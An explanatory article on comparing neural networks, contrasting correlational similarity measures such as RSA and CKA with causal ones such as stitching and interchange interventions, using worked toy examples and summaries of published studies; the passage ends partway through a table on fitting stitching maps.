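# Correlational and causal measures of similarity between neural networks: representational similarity analysis and stitching

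## What makes a similarity measure correlational or causal?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training adjusts these numbers so that the function's outputs fit a task, such as naming the object in a photograph. Two networks trained on the same task rarely end up with the same numbers, even if they differ only in the random values they started from. To score how alike two networks are despite such differences, researchers use similarity measures. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) define 53 of them in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*.

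Many similarity measures are correlational, meaning that they rely on recordings. A researcher shows both networks the same inputs, records their internal activity and computes how closely the structure of one recording matches that of the other. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), for example, correlates the two networks' tables of distances between inputs. A smaller group of measures is causal, meaning that they rely on interventions. The researcher puts activity from one network into the other and observes the output. Stitching, for example, passes one network's activity through a fitted map into the later layers of another. The two kinds of measure can give opposite results for the same pair of networks.

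### Layers, representations and the readout

A network f computes its output in L layers, written f = f_L ∘ … ∘ f_2 ∘ f_1, where layer 1 acts on the input, layer 2 acts on the result, and so on up to layer L. Each layer consists of units ("neurons"), and each unit takes one numerical value for a given input. The values of a layer's D units, listed in a fixed order, form a vector, or a point in D-dimensional space. This vector is the representation of the input at that layer. The vectors for N inputs stack into an N × D matrix, where a row shows one input across all units and a column shows one unit across all inputs. Most correlational measures start from two such matrices whose rows list the same inputs in the same order. The columns need not correspond, because the networks may have different numbers of units, and unit 17 of one has no particular relation to unit 17 of the other.

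Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, use "representation" more strictly, for activity from which an observer can reliably decode the expected content and which, when altered, changes behaviour in the expected way. The looser usage covers any activity that an input produces, whether or not the network uses it. This is an advantage when comparing similarity measures, because the dispute is over whether the network uses the activity.

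A linear map multiplies a vector by a matrix of weights, so each entry of the result is a weighted sum of the original entries. An affine map also adds a constant vector, so x becomes Wx + b. Rotating or stretching a cloud of points is linear, while shifting it requires the added constant. These maps are common in comparisons between networks because an invertible one loses no information. Klabunde and colleagues recount one argument for ignoring the differences such a map introduces, which is that a linear layer immediately afterwards could undo them without changing the network's behaviour.

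*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) splits a network at a chosen layer into two maps, so that f = T ∘ R. The representation map R turns the input into an activity vector, and the task map T, or readout, is all the later layers together, which turn that vector into the output. Activity at the chosen layer affects behaviour only through T, and T may be insensitive to much of it. For example, if a layer has two units and the readout outputs "yes" whenever the first unit is above zero, then the vectors (3, 5) and (3, −40) both give "yes", and so does every vector between them. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) uses the term behavioural null space for the directions along which activity can change without changing behaviour.

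### Reading activity and writing it

A correlational measure is a function of the two matrices alone and does not depend on T. If someone replaced the later layers of both networks with random ones, an RSA score taken at the cut would stay exactly the same. To compute a causal measure, the researcher overwrites some or all of the activity in a running network and lets T compute an output from the altered state, so random later layers would ruin the result. Grant classifies RSA, linear decoding and centred kernel alignment (CKA, a normalised comparison of two networks' tables of similarities between inputs) as correlational, and stitching and interchange interventions as causal. An interchange intervention replaces part of a network's activity with the corresponding part from another input or another network.

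The difference matters because information can be present without being used. Suppose a doorman at a bar checks identity cards that list a name, an address and a date of birth. Anybody can read the address without error, but the doorman looks only at the date of birth, so someone whose card had a different address would still get in. Studying the cards alone would never reveal which line he uses. Comparing the cards of people who got in with those of people who did not could even mislead, if the under-age customers happened to live in the same street. Changing one line at a time and seeing whether the owner still gets in would show which line the doorman uses.

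Networks also carry information they don't use. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count between one and ten black shapes on a grid. This type of network keeps one vector, or token, for each patch of the image, plus a CLS token that combines information from the whole image for the final classification. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the count from a single token. They also used activation patching, in which they saved a token's vector during a run on one image, inserted it at the same layer during a run on another image, and checked whether the answer moved towards the first image's count. In the final layers, probes recovered the count from the object tokens with over 90% accuracy, but patching those tokens had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, probes did poorly on the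 object tokens, but patching still affected the answer. When an object appeared in both a two-object image and a one-object image, moving its token from the first image into the second changed the answer from 1 to 2.

The final-layer result is expected if the classifier takes only the CLS token, as in a standard vision transformer, because by the end of the last layer the object tokens can no longer affect the output. The middle-layer result is more informative, but it comes from a single network and 20 pairs of images, and Huang and Chang call their explanation of it preliminary. Patching the CLS token in the middle layers had no effect even though it already held the count, possibly because later layers were still writing to it. A null result from patching one site at one depth therefore does not show that the information there never matters.

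A network can represent a property that its task does not need, called a nuisance feature. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from the simplest encoder, which adds up word vectors, with 82.2% accuracy, compared with 82.4% for the same encoder trained on an equal amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing. Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors. When the simplest encoder was trained on the full ordinary data, starting from random word vectors instead of pretrained ones lowered the probe's accuracy from 83.7% to 60.1%. Nuisance features are present in the activity matrix just as needed features are, and the matrix alone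 does not show which ones the task needs.

Testing whether a network uses a decodable property therefore requires intervention, and the results so far are mixed. The survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes experiments that removed a property from a network's activity and found that high probe accuracy did not reliably predict a large loss of performance. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing the features that a probe shared with the model flipped the model's output substantially more often than removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe. So probes find some features that drive the model's behaviour, along with many that don't.

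### Representational and functional similarity

The older distinction between representational and functional measures is easy to confuse with this one. Klabunde and colleagues call a measure representational if it compares activity at intermediate layers and functional if it compares outputs. A functional measure is not necessarily causal. The simplest one, disagreement, is the share of inputs on which two classifiers give different answers, and it can be computed from their ordinary outputs without any intervention. It is also a poor way to tell accurate networks apart, because two classifiers that each err on 2% of inputs can disagree on at most 4%, however much their internal computations differ.

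Linear regression is a correlational measure in both directions, even though its score depends on which network is predicted from the other. A researcher fits a linear map that predicts network B's activity from network A's and reports R², the share of B's variance that the prediction accounts for. Suppose that over four inputs A's two units take the values (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and B's single unit takes the same values as A's first unit (1, 1, −1, −1). Predicting B from A gives R² = 1. Predicting A from B recovers A's first unit exactly and its second not at all, so R² = 0.5. This asymmetry reflects only the order of prediction, though it can be mistaken for a causal direction. Each network ran only on its own inputs, so the scores don't measure the effect of one network on the other.

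The same fitted map can also be used in a causal measure. Csiszárik and colleagues fit the map with this kind of regression on recordings, which they call direct matching, then feed the mapped activity into B's later layers and measure how well the combined network performs. The alternative, task-loss matching, fits the map so that the final output is right. Stitching therefore combines a fitted map with an intervention, and only the intervention makes it causal. Klabunde and colleagues classify stitching as a functional measure because the score compares outputs, even though the activity comes from intermediate layers. As a result, "functional similarity" can mean either that two networks give the same answers or that one network can do its task with the other's activity.

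An intervention has to change the activity of only one of the two systems, so the other can be a brain. Sexton and Love (2022), in *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, object that the usual correspondences between brain regions and network layers rest on shared variance, whether or not it is relevant to the task. They replaced a vision network's activity with brain activity and tested whether it could drive the network's object recognition. On three datasets, every region along the ventral visual stream, the brain's pathway for recognising objects, corresponded best to the network's later layers, whereas the standard account matches early regions to early layers. Intervening on the brain instead would require a way to stimulate neurons, so many biological comparisons can intervene only on the network.

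### Four meanings of "shared computation"

Researchers often want to use a similarity score to determine whether two networks compute the same thing, but that phrase is ambiguous. The vision scientist David Marr (1982) proposed three levels for understanding an information-processing system: what it computes, what procedure it uses, and how that procedure is physically implemented. For comparing networks, it helps to distinguish four meanings of "compute the same thing."

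Two networks have the same input-output function if they give the same output for every possible input. Tests can only sample these inputs, and networks that agree on easy inputs may disagree on unfamiliar ones.

Two networks have **the same task information** at the chosen layers if both layers hold the same information about the correct answer. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) defines this condition as I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) = I(Z₁; Y | Z₂) = 0 for representations Z₁ and Z₂ and a task variable Y. This means that once either representation is known, the other adds nothing about Y, but nuisance features may differ. The condition is weak enough that an image and the last layer of a perfect classifier satisfy it, since each determines the label, even though all of the classifier's computation lies between them. The paper therefore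 also defines a version that counts only the information that a limited family of predictors, such as linear ones, can extract.

Two networks can be similar in **using the same intermediate variables in the same way**. In one of Grant's test tasks, a network reads a run of symbols and must then produce an equally long run of responses. One solution keeps a running count in its activity. Another recomputes the count from the whole sequence at every step. Their outputs may be identical, but overwriting the count halfway through changes only the first solution's later outputs, because the second recomputes the count. Researchers test for such a variable by writing a small program that contains it, swapping the corresponding part of the network's activity between inputs, and checking whether the output matches the program's prediction. The share of swaps that produce the predicted output is the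 interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

**The same implementation in units.** Individual units in one network have counterparts in the other that respond to the same inputs and serve the same function. Of the four, this requires the closest match in physical detail, and people rarely mean something this strict by "computation".

The common measures address the following questions.

| Measure | What the researcher does | Kind | Question it addresses |
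|---|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | Compares answers to ordinary inputs | Functional, no intervention | Do the networks compute the same function on these inputs? |
| RSA and CKA | Compares tables of relations between inputs | Correlational | Do both networks arrange the inputs in the same way? |
| Regression | Predicts one recording from the other | Correlational | How much of one network's activity is linearly predictable from the other's? |
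| Unit matching | Pairs units whose responses correlate | Correlational | Do individual units respond alike? |
| Stitching | Feeds mapped activity into the receiving network | Causal | Does the source activity hold the task information in a form that the map and the later layers can use? |
| Interchange intervention | Swaps part of the activity | Causal | Does this part of the activity play the role of a particular variable? |

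RSA and CKA fit none of the four meanings directly. They compare the geometry of networks' representations, meaning the distances and angles among them, and connecting that geometry to task information or intermediate variables takes a further argument. Still, *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) reports that RSA, linear CKA (the version based on dot products) and a unit-matching measure were the most reliable at telling apart known families of models and known regions of the cortex. But sorting networks by family does not show whether one of them could run on another's activity.

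## What does representational similarity analysis measure, and what does it ignore?

RSA measures how well the distances between one system's responses to a set of inputs match the distances between another system's responses to the same inputs. The neuroscientists Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini introduced it in 2008. *Representational maps in the brain* describes an influential early application that compared people with monkeys. Both species looked at images of animate and inanimate objects while experimenters measured activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway. The human data came from brain scans and the monkey data from single neurons. A voxel, the small block of tissue that a scanner measures, has no counterpart among a monkey's neurons, so the two recordings can't be compared directly, voxel to neuron. But each recording gives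 a distance between the responses to any two images, and those distances are comparable.

### From recordings to a score

RSA takes four steps:

1. Choose N inputs and present them to both networks.
2. Record the activity at one layer of each network. This gives two matrices with one row per input.
3. Within each network, compute the distance between every pair of rows. The result is an N × N table, the representational dissimilarity matrix.
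4. Take the N(N − 1)/2 entries above the diagonal of each table and correlate the two lists.

The diagonal holds only zeros, because each input is at distance zero from itself, and the lower half of the table repeats the upper half. Step 3 removes the need for matching units, since a distance is one number however many units contribute to it. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues' *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (2014) uses the table to summarise which distinctions between stimuli a representation emphasises and which it plays down.

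Steps 3 and 4 each leave a choice open, so *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, splits RSA into an inner function and an outer one. The inner function compares two inputs within a network. It can be the ordinary (Euclidean) distance, its square, or one minus the correlation between the two activity vectors. The outer function compares the two tables. According to *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021), the 2008 proposal used Spearman correlation, which replaces each entry by its rank before correlating. Others use Pearson correlation, which uses the values themselves, or the cosine between the two lists. Two papers that both report an RSA score may therefore have computed different things. The choice of inputs also matters, because if two features always vary together in the chosen set, the distances cannot separate the two features.

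### Network P

Suppose each input has three features, a, b and c, each either 1 or −1, which gives eight possible inputs. Network P has a layer with two units that represents each input as (a, 3b), so the layer does not store c. P outputs a, and its readout never uses the second unit, so b is a nuisance feature.

If two inputs have different values of *a*, their activations on the first unit differ by 2, which adds 2² = 4 to their squared distance. If they have different values of *b*, their activations on the second unit differ by 6, which adds 6² = 36. The eight inputs form 28 pairs.

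| Stored features that differ | Squared distance in P | Number of pairs | Does P's output differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (only c differs) | 0 | 4 | No |
| a | 4 | 8 | Yes |
| b | 36 | 8 | No |
| a and b | 40 | 8 | Yes |

The squared distance between two inputs that get the same answer from P can be nine times the squared distance between two that get opposite answers. Summed over all pairs, b accounts for 576 of the 640 units of squared distance, or 90%.

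The effect on a score shows when P's table is compared with two reference tables, one for a layer that stores only a and one for a layer that stores only b. The Pearson correlation of the squared distances is 0.99 with the b table and −0.06 with the a table, even though a alone determines P's behaviour. The correlation with the a table is slightly negative because the pairs leave out each input's comparison with itself. As a result, two thirds of the 12 pairs that share b differ in a, compared with half of the 16 pairs that differ in b.

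### Linear CKA and its relation to RSA

Machine-learning researchers more often use CKA, which Simon Kornblith and colleagues proposed in 2019. Its linear version starts from dot products instead of distances. The dot product of two activity vectors is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, and it is large and positive when the vectors are long and point the same way. The researcher first subtracts each unit's average over the inputs, then tabulates the dot products of all pairs of inputs. Calling the resulting centred tables (or kernels) K and L for the two networks,

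CKA = tr(KL) / (‖K‖ ‖L‖).

Here tr(KL) is the sum of the products of corresponding entries of K and L, and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of K's squared entries. CKA is therefore the cosine of the angle between K and L, with each table read as one long list of numbers, and it ranges from 0 to 1.

P's units average zero, so its dot products need no correction. The dot product is 10 for two inputs that share both a and b, 8 if only a differs, −8 if only b differs and −10 if both differ. Comparing this table with that of a layer storing only a gives a CKA of 1/√82, or 0.11. For a layer storing only b, it is 9/√82, or 0.99. The second unit has three times the range of the first, so it has nine times the variance. CKA squares the variances, so the 82 is 1² + 9².

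The numbers resemble those from RSA for a reason that Williams (2024), in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*, says researchers had overlooked. The squared distance between inputs i and j follows from the dot products:

D_ij = K_ii + K_jj − 2K_ij.

For two inputs that differ only in a, P gives 10 + 10 − 2 × 8 = 4, as before. Centring the distance table subtracts the averages of its rows and columns, so that every row and column sums to zero. The term K_ii is constant along row i and K_jj is constant down column j, so centring removes both and leaves −2 times the centred kernel. The factor −2 appears in both networks' tables and cancels in the cosine, so linear CKA is exactly RSA with squared Euclidean distances, centred tables and a cosine as the outer function.

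Most RSA studies do not centre their tables, and this can change the similarity score a great deal. *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) gives an example with three inputs and two units in which CKA is 0 but the uncentred cosine is about 1/3, the lowest value it can take with three points in a plane. The uncentred cosine is inflated because distances are never negative. Network P's score is inflated in the same way.

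| Score | P against a layer storing only a | P against a layer storing only b |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of squared distances, not centred | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Spearman correlation of distances | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Linear CKA | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| Pearson correlation of squared distances | −0.06 | 0.99 |

Every variant scores b far higher than a. But the score for a ranges from −0.06 to 0.58 on the same recordings, so a value such as 0.5 means little unless the reader knows which variant produced it.

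### What leaves the score unchanged

Linear CKA and RSA with Euclidean distances give the same result if you add the same vector to every representation in a layer, multiply all of the layer's activity by one number, or rotate or reflect the whole cloud of points. In *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026) list invariance to these three changes as the standard requirements for a similarity measure.

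Ignoring rotation has the largest consequences. Rotating P's activity by 45 degrees gives a layer whose units store (a − 3b)/√2 and (a + 3b)/√2. Each unit now mixes both features, but every distance is unchanged, so this layer and P get a perfect score. A readout could still recover a by adding the two units' activities and dividing by √2.

Stretching a recording along one direction and not the others changes the score. Soares and colleagues also list this sensitivity as a requirement, with good reason. If a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, some invertible linear map will turn almost any recording into almost any other, so nearly every pair of networks would count as identical under a measure that ignored all such maps.

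The drawback of this sensitivity is that the score depends on how strongly a layer expresses each feature. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) analyses this problem for linear CKA. Scaling or duplicating a feature changes its weight in the kernel, and adding a redundant feature can introduce a new pattern. A layer with one unit storing a and nine units each storing b has the same distances as P, since nine differences of 2 contribute 9 × 4 = 36 to the squared distance. In general, a feature's share of the total squared distance equals its share of the layer's variance, so large-variance directions dominate the comparison. Lampinen and colleagues describe trained networks that give some features far more variance than others that are equally useful for the task.

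Variance is not necessarily a fair guide to importance, because the readout need not use each direction in proportion to its variance. Neither formula includes the readout, so all eight scores in the table above would be the same if P output b instead of a. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) shows that CKA quantifies the agreement between the best linear readouts of two layers, averaged over possible tasks. But these are readouts that a researcher could fit, and the average gives no special weight to the network's own readout.

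### Rank correlation and outliers

Even as measures of geometry alone, the scores have known distortions, one of which comes from the outer function. Spearman correlation depends only on the order of the distances, so the jump from 4 to 36 in P's table counts for no more than the step from 36 to 40, and the score against the a table rises from −0.06 to 0.30. In real data the choice sometimes hardly matters. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) repeated an analysis of brain activity during scene viewing with Spearman in place of Pearson, and the alignment strengths of the brain regions correlated at 0.99 between the two versions. When CKA replaced RSA, the correlation was 0.91. CKA raised the scores of a region in the lateral occipitotemporal cortex and lowered those of early visual areas, which the study attributes to CKA's sensitivity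 to a few dominant components.

Outliers are a second problem, and they can be dimensions or inputs. An outlier dimension is a unit or direction with far more variance than the rest, such as b in P. An outlier input produces activity far from that of all other inputs. If the same input is an outlier in both networks, its distances dominate both tables and CKA approaches 1, regardless of the other inputs. If it is an outlier in only one network, the score can drop sharply, and Soares and colleagues note that a few such inputs can make two perfectly aligned representations look misaligned.

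The Triplet Similarity Index ignores the sizes of distances. It is the share of input triplets (A, B, C) for which both networks agree on whether A is closer to B than to C. For unrelated representations without ties, it averages ½ regardless of the number of inputs or units. Outliers have a provably limited effect. If 10 of 1,000 inputs are outliers, the index differs by at most about 0.03 from its value on the clean inputs. The index is easier to interpret than a raw CKA value, but it is still computed only from recorded activations. A nuisance feature with a large variance determines which inputs are close to one another, as well as the distances between them.

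### Few inputs, many units and calibration

A more serious distortion arises when a layer has many units and the researcher uses few inputs. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that unrelated representations then score as similar under CKA. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles to one another, so every input is about equally far from every other in both networks, and the two tables of distances match well.

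Gröger and colleagues derive that this chance level grows with d/n, where d is the number of units and n the number of inputs. For independent Gaussian noise, CKA is roughly d/(n + d), which is about 0.5 when d equals n and about 0.89 when there are eight units per input. Greater width alone can therefore make networks look more alike.

Much of this bias comes from the diagonal of the kernel, where each input is compared with itself. A standard correction, unbiased CKA, sets the diagonal to zero and adjusts the remaining terms. RSA with a Pearson or Spearman correlation already excludes the diagonal, and randomly shuffling one network's inputs gives an average score of exactly zero. Gröger and colleagues extend their argument to measures built on pairwise distances in general, but the average score of this form of RSA has no such bias.

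A second bias, which affects every measure, favors deeper networks. Researchers often do not know which layers to compare, so they score all pairs and report the highest value. Deeper networks have more pairs, and the highest of many chance scores tends to be larger than the highest of a few. In a simulation with pure noise and eight units per input, the highest CKA was systematically larger for networks with 128 layers than for networks with two.

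Gröger and colleagues correct for both biases by shuffling. They keep one network's recording fixed, permute the rows of the other so that the inputs no longer correspond, and recompute the score, for example 200 times. The value that only 5% of the scores exceed becomes a threshold τ. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0),

where s is the original score. A CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20, and anything at or below 0.50 becomes zero. If the researcher reports the best of many layer pairs, each shuffle must repeat the whole search and keep its best value too.

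They applied this calibration to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal by Minyoung Huh and colleagues that neural networks' representations become more alike as the networks grow, even across vision and language. They tested 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model on 1,024 image–text pairs, with between 0.19 and 8 units per input. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after. For a measure that counts how many of each input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The chance level of this measure is only 10/1,023, or about 1%, so calibration had little to remove.

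Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours, but find little evidence that they converge on overall geometry. "Little evidence" seems the right strength for the second conclusion, because a correlation of 0.45 is weaker than 0.86 but is not zero. Shuffling tests only whether two geometries match better than chance. It would not remove P's resemblance to b, because that resemblance is real.

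Brain data pose a further problem because researchers must first estimate the activity patterns from noisy scans. Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019) show in *Representational structure or task structure?* that the regression usually used for this estimation introduces spurious structure into the similarity table. This bias does not arise with artificial networks, because researchers can read their activity exactly.

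### Noise in the training data

Two networks can also differ because each has learned the accidents of its own training set. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained identical networks on separate datasets from the same source, with random noise added to the correct answers. In the simplest case the networks were linear with one hidden layer, and the alignment had an exact formula. Let SNR be the signal-to-noise ratio and α the number of training examples per input dimension. When α is above 1, the correlation between what the two networks learn is

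ρ = SNR / (SNR + 1/(α − 1)).

With signal and noise of equal strength (SNR = 1), ρ is 0.91 at α = 11, 0.50 at α = 2 and 0.09 at α = 1.1. Below α = 1 a different formula applies, and ρ rises to 0.17 at α = 0.5. ρ is lowest at α = 1, where the network has just enough freedom to fit every training example exactly, including the noise. Umar and Laio found the same pattern in nonlinear networks and on real classification tasks, where wrong labels served as the noise. Better performance on new data did not reliably come with higher alignment.

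They measured how well an input's nearest neighbour in one network predicts its neighbours in the other. They chose this over RSA or CKA because they consider CKA unsuited to strongly curved representations. The result therefore applies to RSA only by analogy, though the mechanism does not depend on the measure. This problem also differs from that of too few inputs, because the networks here have learned different things and calibrating the score should not remove the difference. A low score between two networks trained on small or noisy datasets may reflect the data more than how either network solves the task.

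### How a population organises its units

Rotation leaves every distance unchanged, so RSA and CKA cannot detect how work is divided among units. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in trained networks in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They trained small convolutional networks to recognise handwritten digits and studied a layer of 800 units that feeds directly into the ten outputs. They trained 20 networks normally and 20 with an added penalty that pushed units with the same preferred digit to respond alike, which split the layer into groups of units specialised for particular digits. Accuracy was close to 98.5% for both kinds of network.

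RSA treats each input as a point and measures the distances between inputs. To measure how the units are organised, Bertram and colleagues instead treated each unit as a point, placed according to its responses. They compared the shapes of the resulting clouds with the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which measures how well the distances within one cloud can be matched to those within another.

| Measure | Ordinary networks | Specialist networks | Significant difference? |
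|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 | No |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 | No |
| Similarity of unit organisation | 0.958 | 0.502 | Yes |
| Overlap of units important to different digits | 0.463 | 0.407 | Yes |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred digits | 0.318 | 0.282 | Yes |

The first three rows give similarity to the ordinary networks. RSA and CKA did not detect a large change in organisation in the main experiment, but they did detect it when the penalty was stronger. In a series of runs with increasing penalties, RSA with the ordinary network fell from 0.968 at the strength used in the main experiment to 0.897 at five times that strength.

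The same insensitivity appeared in recordings from the mouse retina and visual cortex. RSA and CKA between a random 5% of the neurons and the full population were already close to their maximum. Bertram and colleagues also picked about 100 neurons in two ways, spread evenly over the cloud of units or bunched into ten tight clusters. In the retina, RSA with the full population was 0.89 for the spread sample and 0.95 for the bunched one. Exceptions included an artificial model of neural activity, in which RSA fell from 0.88 to 0.75 when the sample was bunched.

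The specialist networks clearly differ from ordinary ones in implementation, the strictest of the four senses of "shared computation", but the evidence that they differ in any broader sense is weaker. Bertram and colleagues measured each unit's importance to each digit with gradients, which estimate the effect of small changes, and the overlap fell only from 0.463 to 0.407. The deficit on blurred digits was significant when averaged over the heavier levels of blur, but not at any single level. The penalty also made individual units more selective, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not separate this effect from that of the grouping itself. They did not feed the activity of one kind of network into the other, so the experiment does not show whether an ordinary network's readout could have worked with a specialist's representation.

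## How does stitching test whether one network can use another's activity?

Bertram and colleagues did not use stitching, in which a researcher joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and measures how well the combined network does the task.

### Building and scoring a stitched network

The source network, A, supplies the activity, and the receiving network, B, supplies the later layers. The procedure has five steps:

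1. Freeze both networks, so that none of their weights can change.
2. Cut each network at a chosen layer. Keep A's layers up to the cut (its representation map, R_A) and B's layers after the cut (its readout, T_B).
3. Insert a stitching map S, which turns an activity vector from A into a vector of the size that B's later layers expect.
4. Fit S on training inputs and change nothing else.
5. Run the combined network on new inputs and compare its accuracy with B's own.

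The combined network computes

F(x) = T_B(S(R_A(x))),

while B on its own computes T_B(R_B(x)). Both end in T_B, so their outputs can differ only if S(R_A(x)) differs from R_B(x) in a way that affects B's later layers.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, score the result with the stitching penalty:

penalty = min_S E(T_B ∘ S ∘ R_A) − E(T_B ∘ R_B).

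Here E is the error rate on the task, and the minimum runs over all maps of the permitted kind. A penalty of zero means that A's activity works as well in B's later layers as B's own activity does, and a negative penalty means that it works better. Researchers can't try every map, so in practice they fit one on training data and measure the penalty on test data. If B's error rate on test images is 8% and the stitched network's is 11%, the penalty is 3 percentage points. Csiszárik and colleagues instead divide the stitched network's accuracy by B's, which here gives 89/92, or 97%.

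Suppose the receiving network is P from the previous section, whose layer holds (a, 3b) and whose readout returns a. One source layer stores only a, and another stores only b. For the source that stores a, a map that turns x into (x, 0) is enough, because P's readout reads a from the first unit and ignores the second. The stitched network is right on all eight inputs, so the penalty is zero. For the source that stores b, whatever the map puts in P's first unit can depend only on b. Among the four inputs that share a value of b, a is 1 for two and −1 for two, so the stitched network is right half the time. The penalty is 50 points, and a more powerful map would not lower it, because the source holds no information about a.

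### The first stitched networks

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) introduced stitching in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*. They wanted to know whether networks with different weights capture the same visual information. Their receiving network was AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. They replaced its first layers with those of three other networks. One had learned from ImageNet too, one from Places, a collection of photographs of scenes, and one from a mixture of the two. They fitted the map on ImageNet photographs so that the stitched network would name the right object. AlexNet's own error was 43%, and the stitched networks had these errors:

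| Last layer taken from the source | ImageNet source | Places source | Mixed source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| Second | 46% | 47% | 46% |
| Third | 46% | 50% | 47% |
| Fourth | 46% | 54% | 49% |
| Fifth | 50% | 65% | 52% |

Passing the activity across without a map produced an error above 99%. The units of different networks do not correspond, so some map is necessary even if the networks have learned the same features.

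With a map, the first two layers transferred from every source with a loss of at most 4 points. The fifth layer lost 7 points when it came from the ImageNet source and 22 when it came from the Places source. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that early layers hold a generic code for images and that later layers are more specific to their task. Even the worst combination did far better than chance, so the features were compatible to some extent at every depth.

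### Different seeds, different training, better sources

Two groups independently took up the method in 2021. Bansal and colleagues used it to decide between two extreme views of training. In the first, every training run ends in its own incompatible solution. In the second, all successful networks arrive at roughly the same internal representations. The second view predicts that good networks can exchange early layers with only a small penalty, and that the early layers of a better network will improve a weaker one.

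Bansal and colleagues first stitched pairs of networks that were trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images in ten categories, and differed only in their random starting weights. They tested six models, including a five-layer convolutional network, a 164-layer ResNet and a vision transformer, and stitched each pair at several depths. The penalty never went much above 3 points. The result was similar for networks trained on separate sets of images. They call this property stitching connectivity and conjecture that almost all solutions reached by standard training have it.

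Bansal and colleagues next varied the training method. Self-supervised methods learn a representation from unlabelled images, after which a researcher adds a simple classifier. Stitching three such networks into an ImageNet network of the same architecture, trained entirely with labels, lowered accuracy by at most about 5 points. They also trained source networks on CIFAR-10 with weaker labels. The first half of a source network still worked as well in a normally trained network as that network's own early layers when the source had learned only to tell animals from objects, or when half of its labels were random, but not when all of them were.

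To test whether better sources help, researchers trained networks on 5,000, 10,000 and 25,000 images and stitched each into the later layers of a network trained on 10,000. The source trained on 25,000 images lowered the receiving network's error. Sources with wider layers or longer training also improved weaker networks. These stitches could easily have failed, because a network that sees more images might learn features that a weaker network's later layers cannot decode. Since the stitching map is also trained, which might lower the error with any source, the experiment includes a fair baseline: a source trained on the same 10,000 images as the receiver.

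The amount of training data mattered most in the middle layers, so Bansal and colleagues trained about half of a network's layers, those at the two ends, on 5,000 images, froze them, and trained the rest on the full set. This network came within 2 or 3 points of one trained entirely on the full set.

Csiszárik and colleagues stitched pairs of convolutional networks that had the same architecture but different starting weights. They used three architectures. A ten-layer network and a 20-layer ResNet classified CIFAR-10 images, and Inception V1 predicted 40 yes-or-no attributes of faces in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. At most layers, the stitched ResNets were nearly as accurate as the receiving network. Stitching directly after the first convolutional layer worked worst, but still gave 80% of the receiving network's accuracy. Pairs of wider networks did better than pairs of narrow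 ones.

Stitches between two CelebA networks reached between 99.8% and 100.1% of the receiver's accuracy. With a source trained on ImageNet instead, the figure fell from 99.8% at the earliest cut to 97.0% at the latest. These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing what a useless source would score. Most faces share the same answer on many of the attributes, so a classifier that always gives the more common answer already reaches 87.6% of the receiver's accuracy, as Csiszárik and colleagues point out. The ImageNet source at the latest cut therefore closes about 76% of the gap between that baseline and the receiver's accuracy.

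### What to fit the map to

Researchers have fitted stitching maps to four targets. In the table, A(x) and B(x) are the networks' ordinary outputs, y is the correct answer, and ℓ is a loss that grows as two outputs become more different.

| Target | Quantity to minimise | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | ℓ(F(x), y) | The map and B's later layers can turn A's activity into correct answers |
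| The receiving network's outputs | ℓ(F(x), B(x)) | They can turn A's activity into B's answers, including B's mistakes |
| The source network's outputs | ℓ(F(x), A(x)) | A's own behaviour can pass through B's later layers |
| The receiving network's activity at the cut (direct matching) | ‖S(R_A(x)) − R_B(x)‖² | A map of this kind can predict B's activity from A's |

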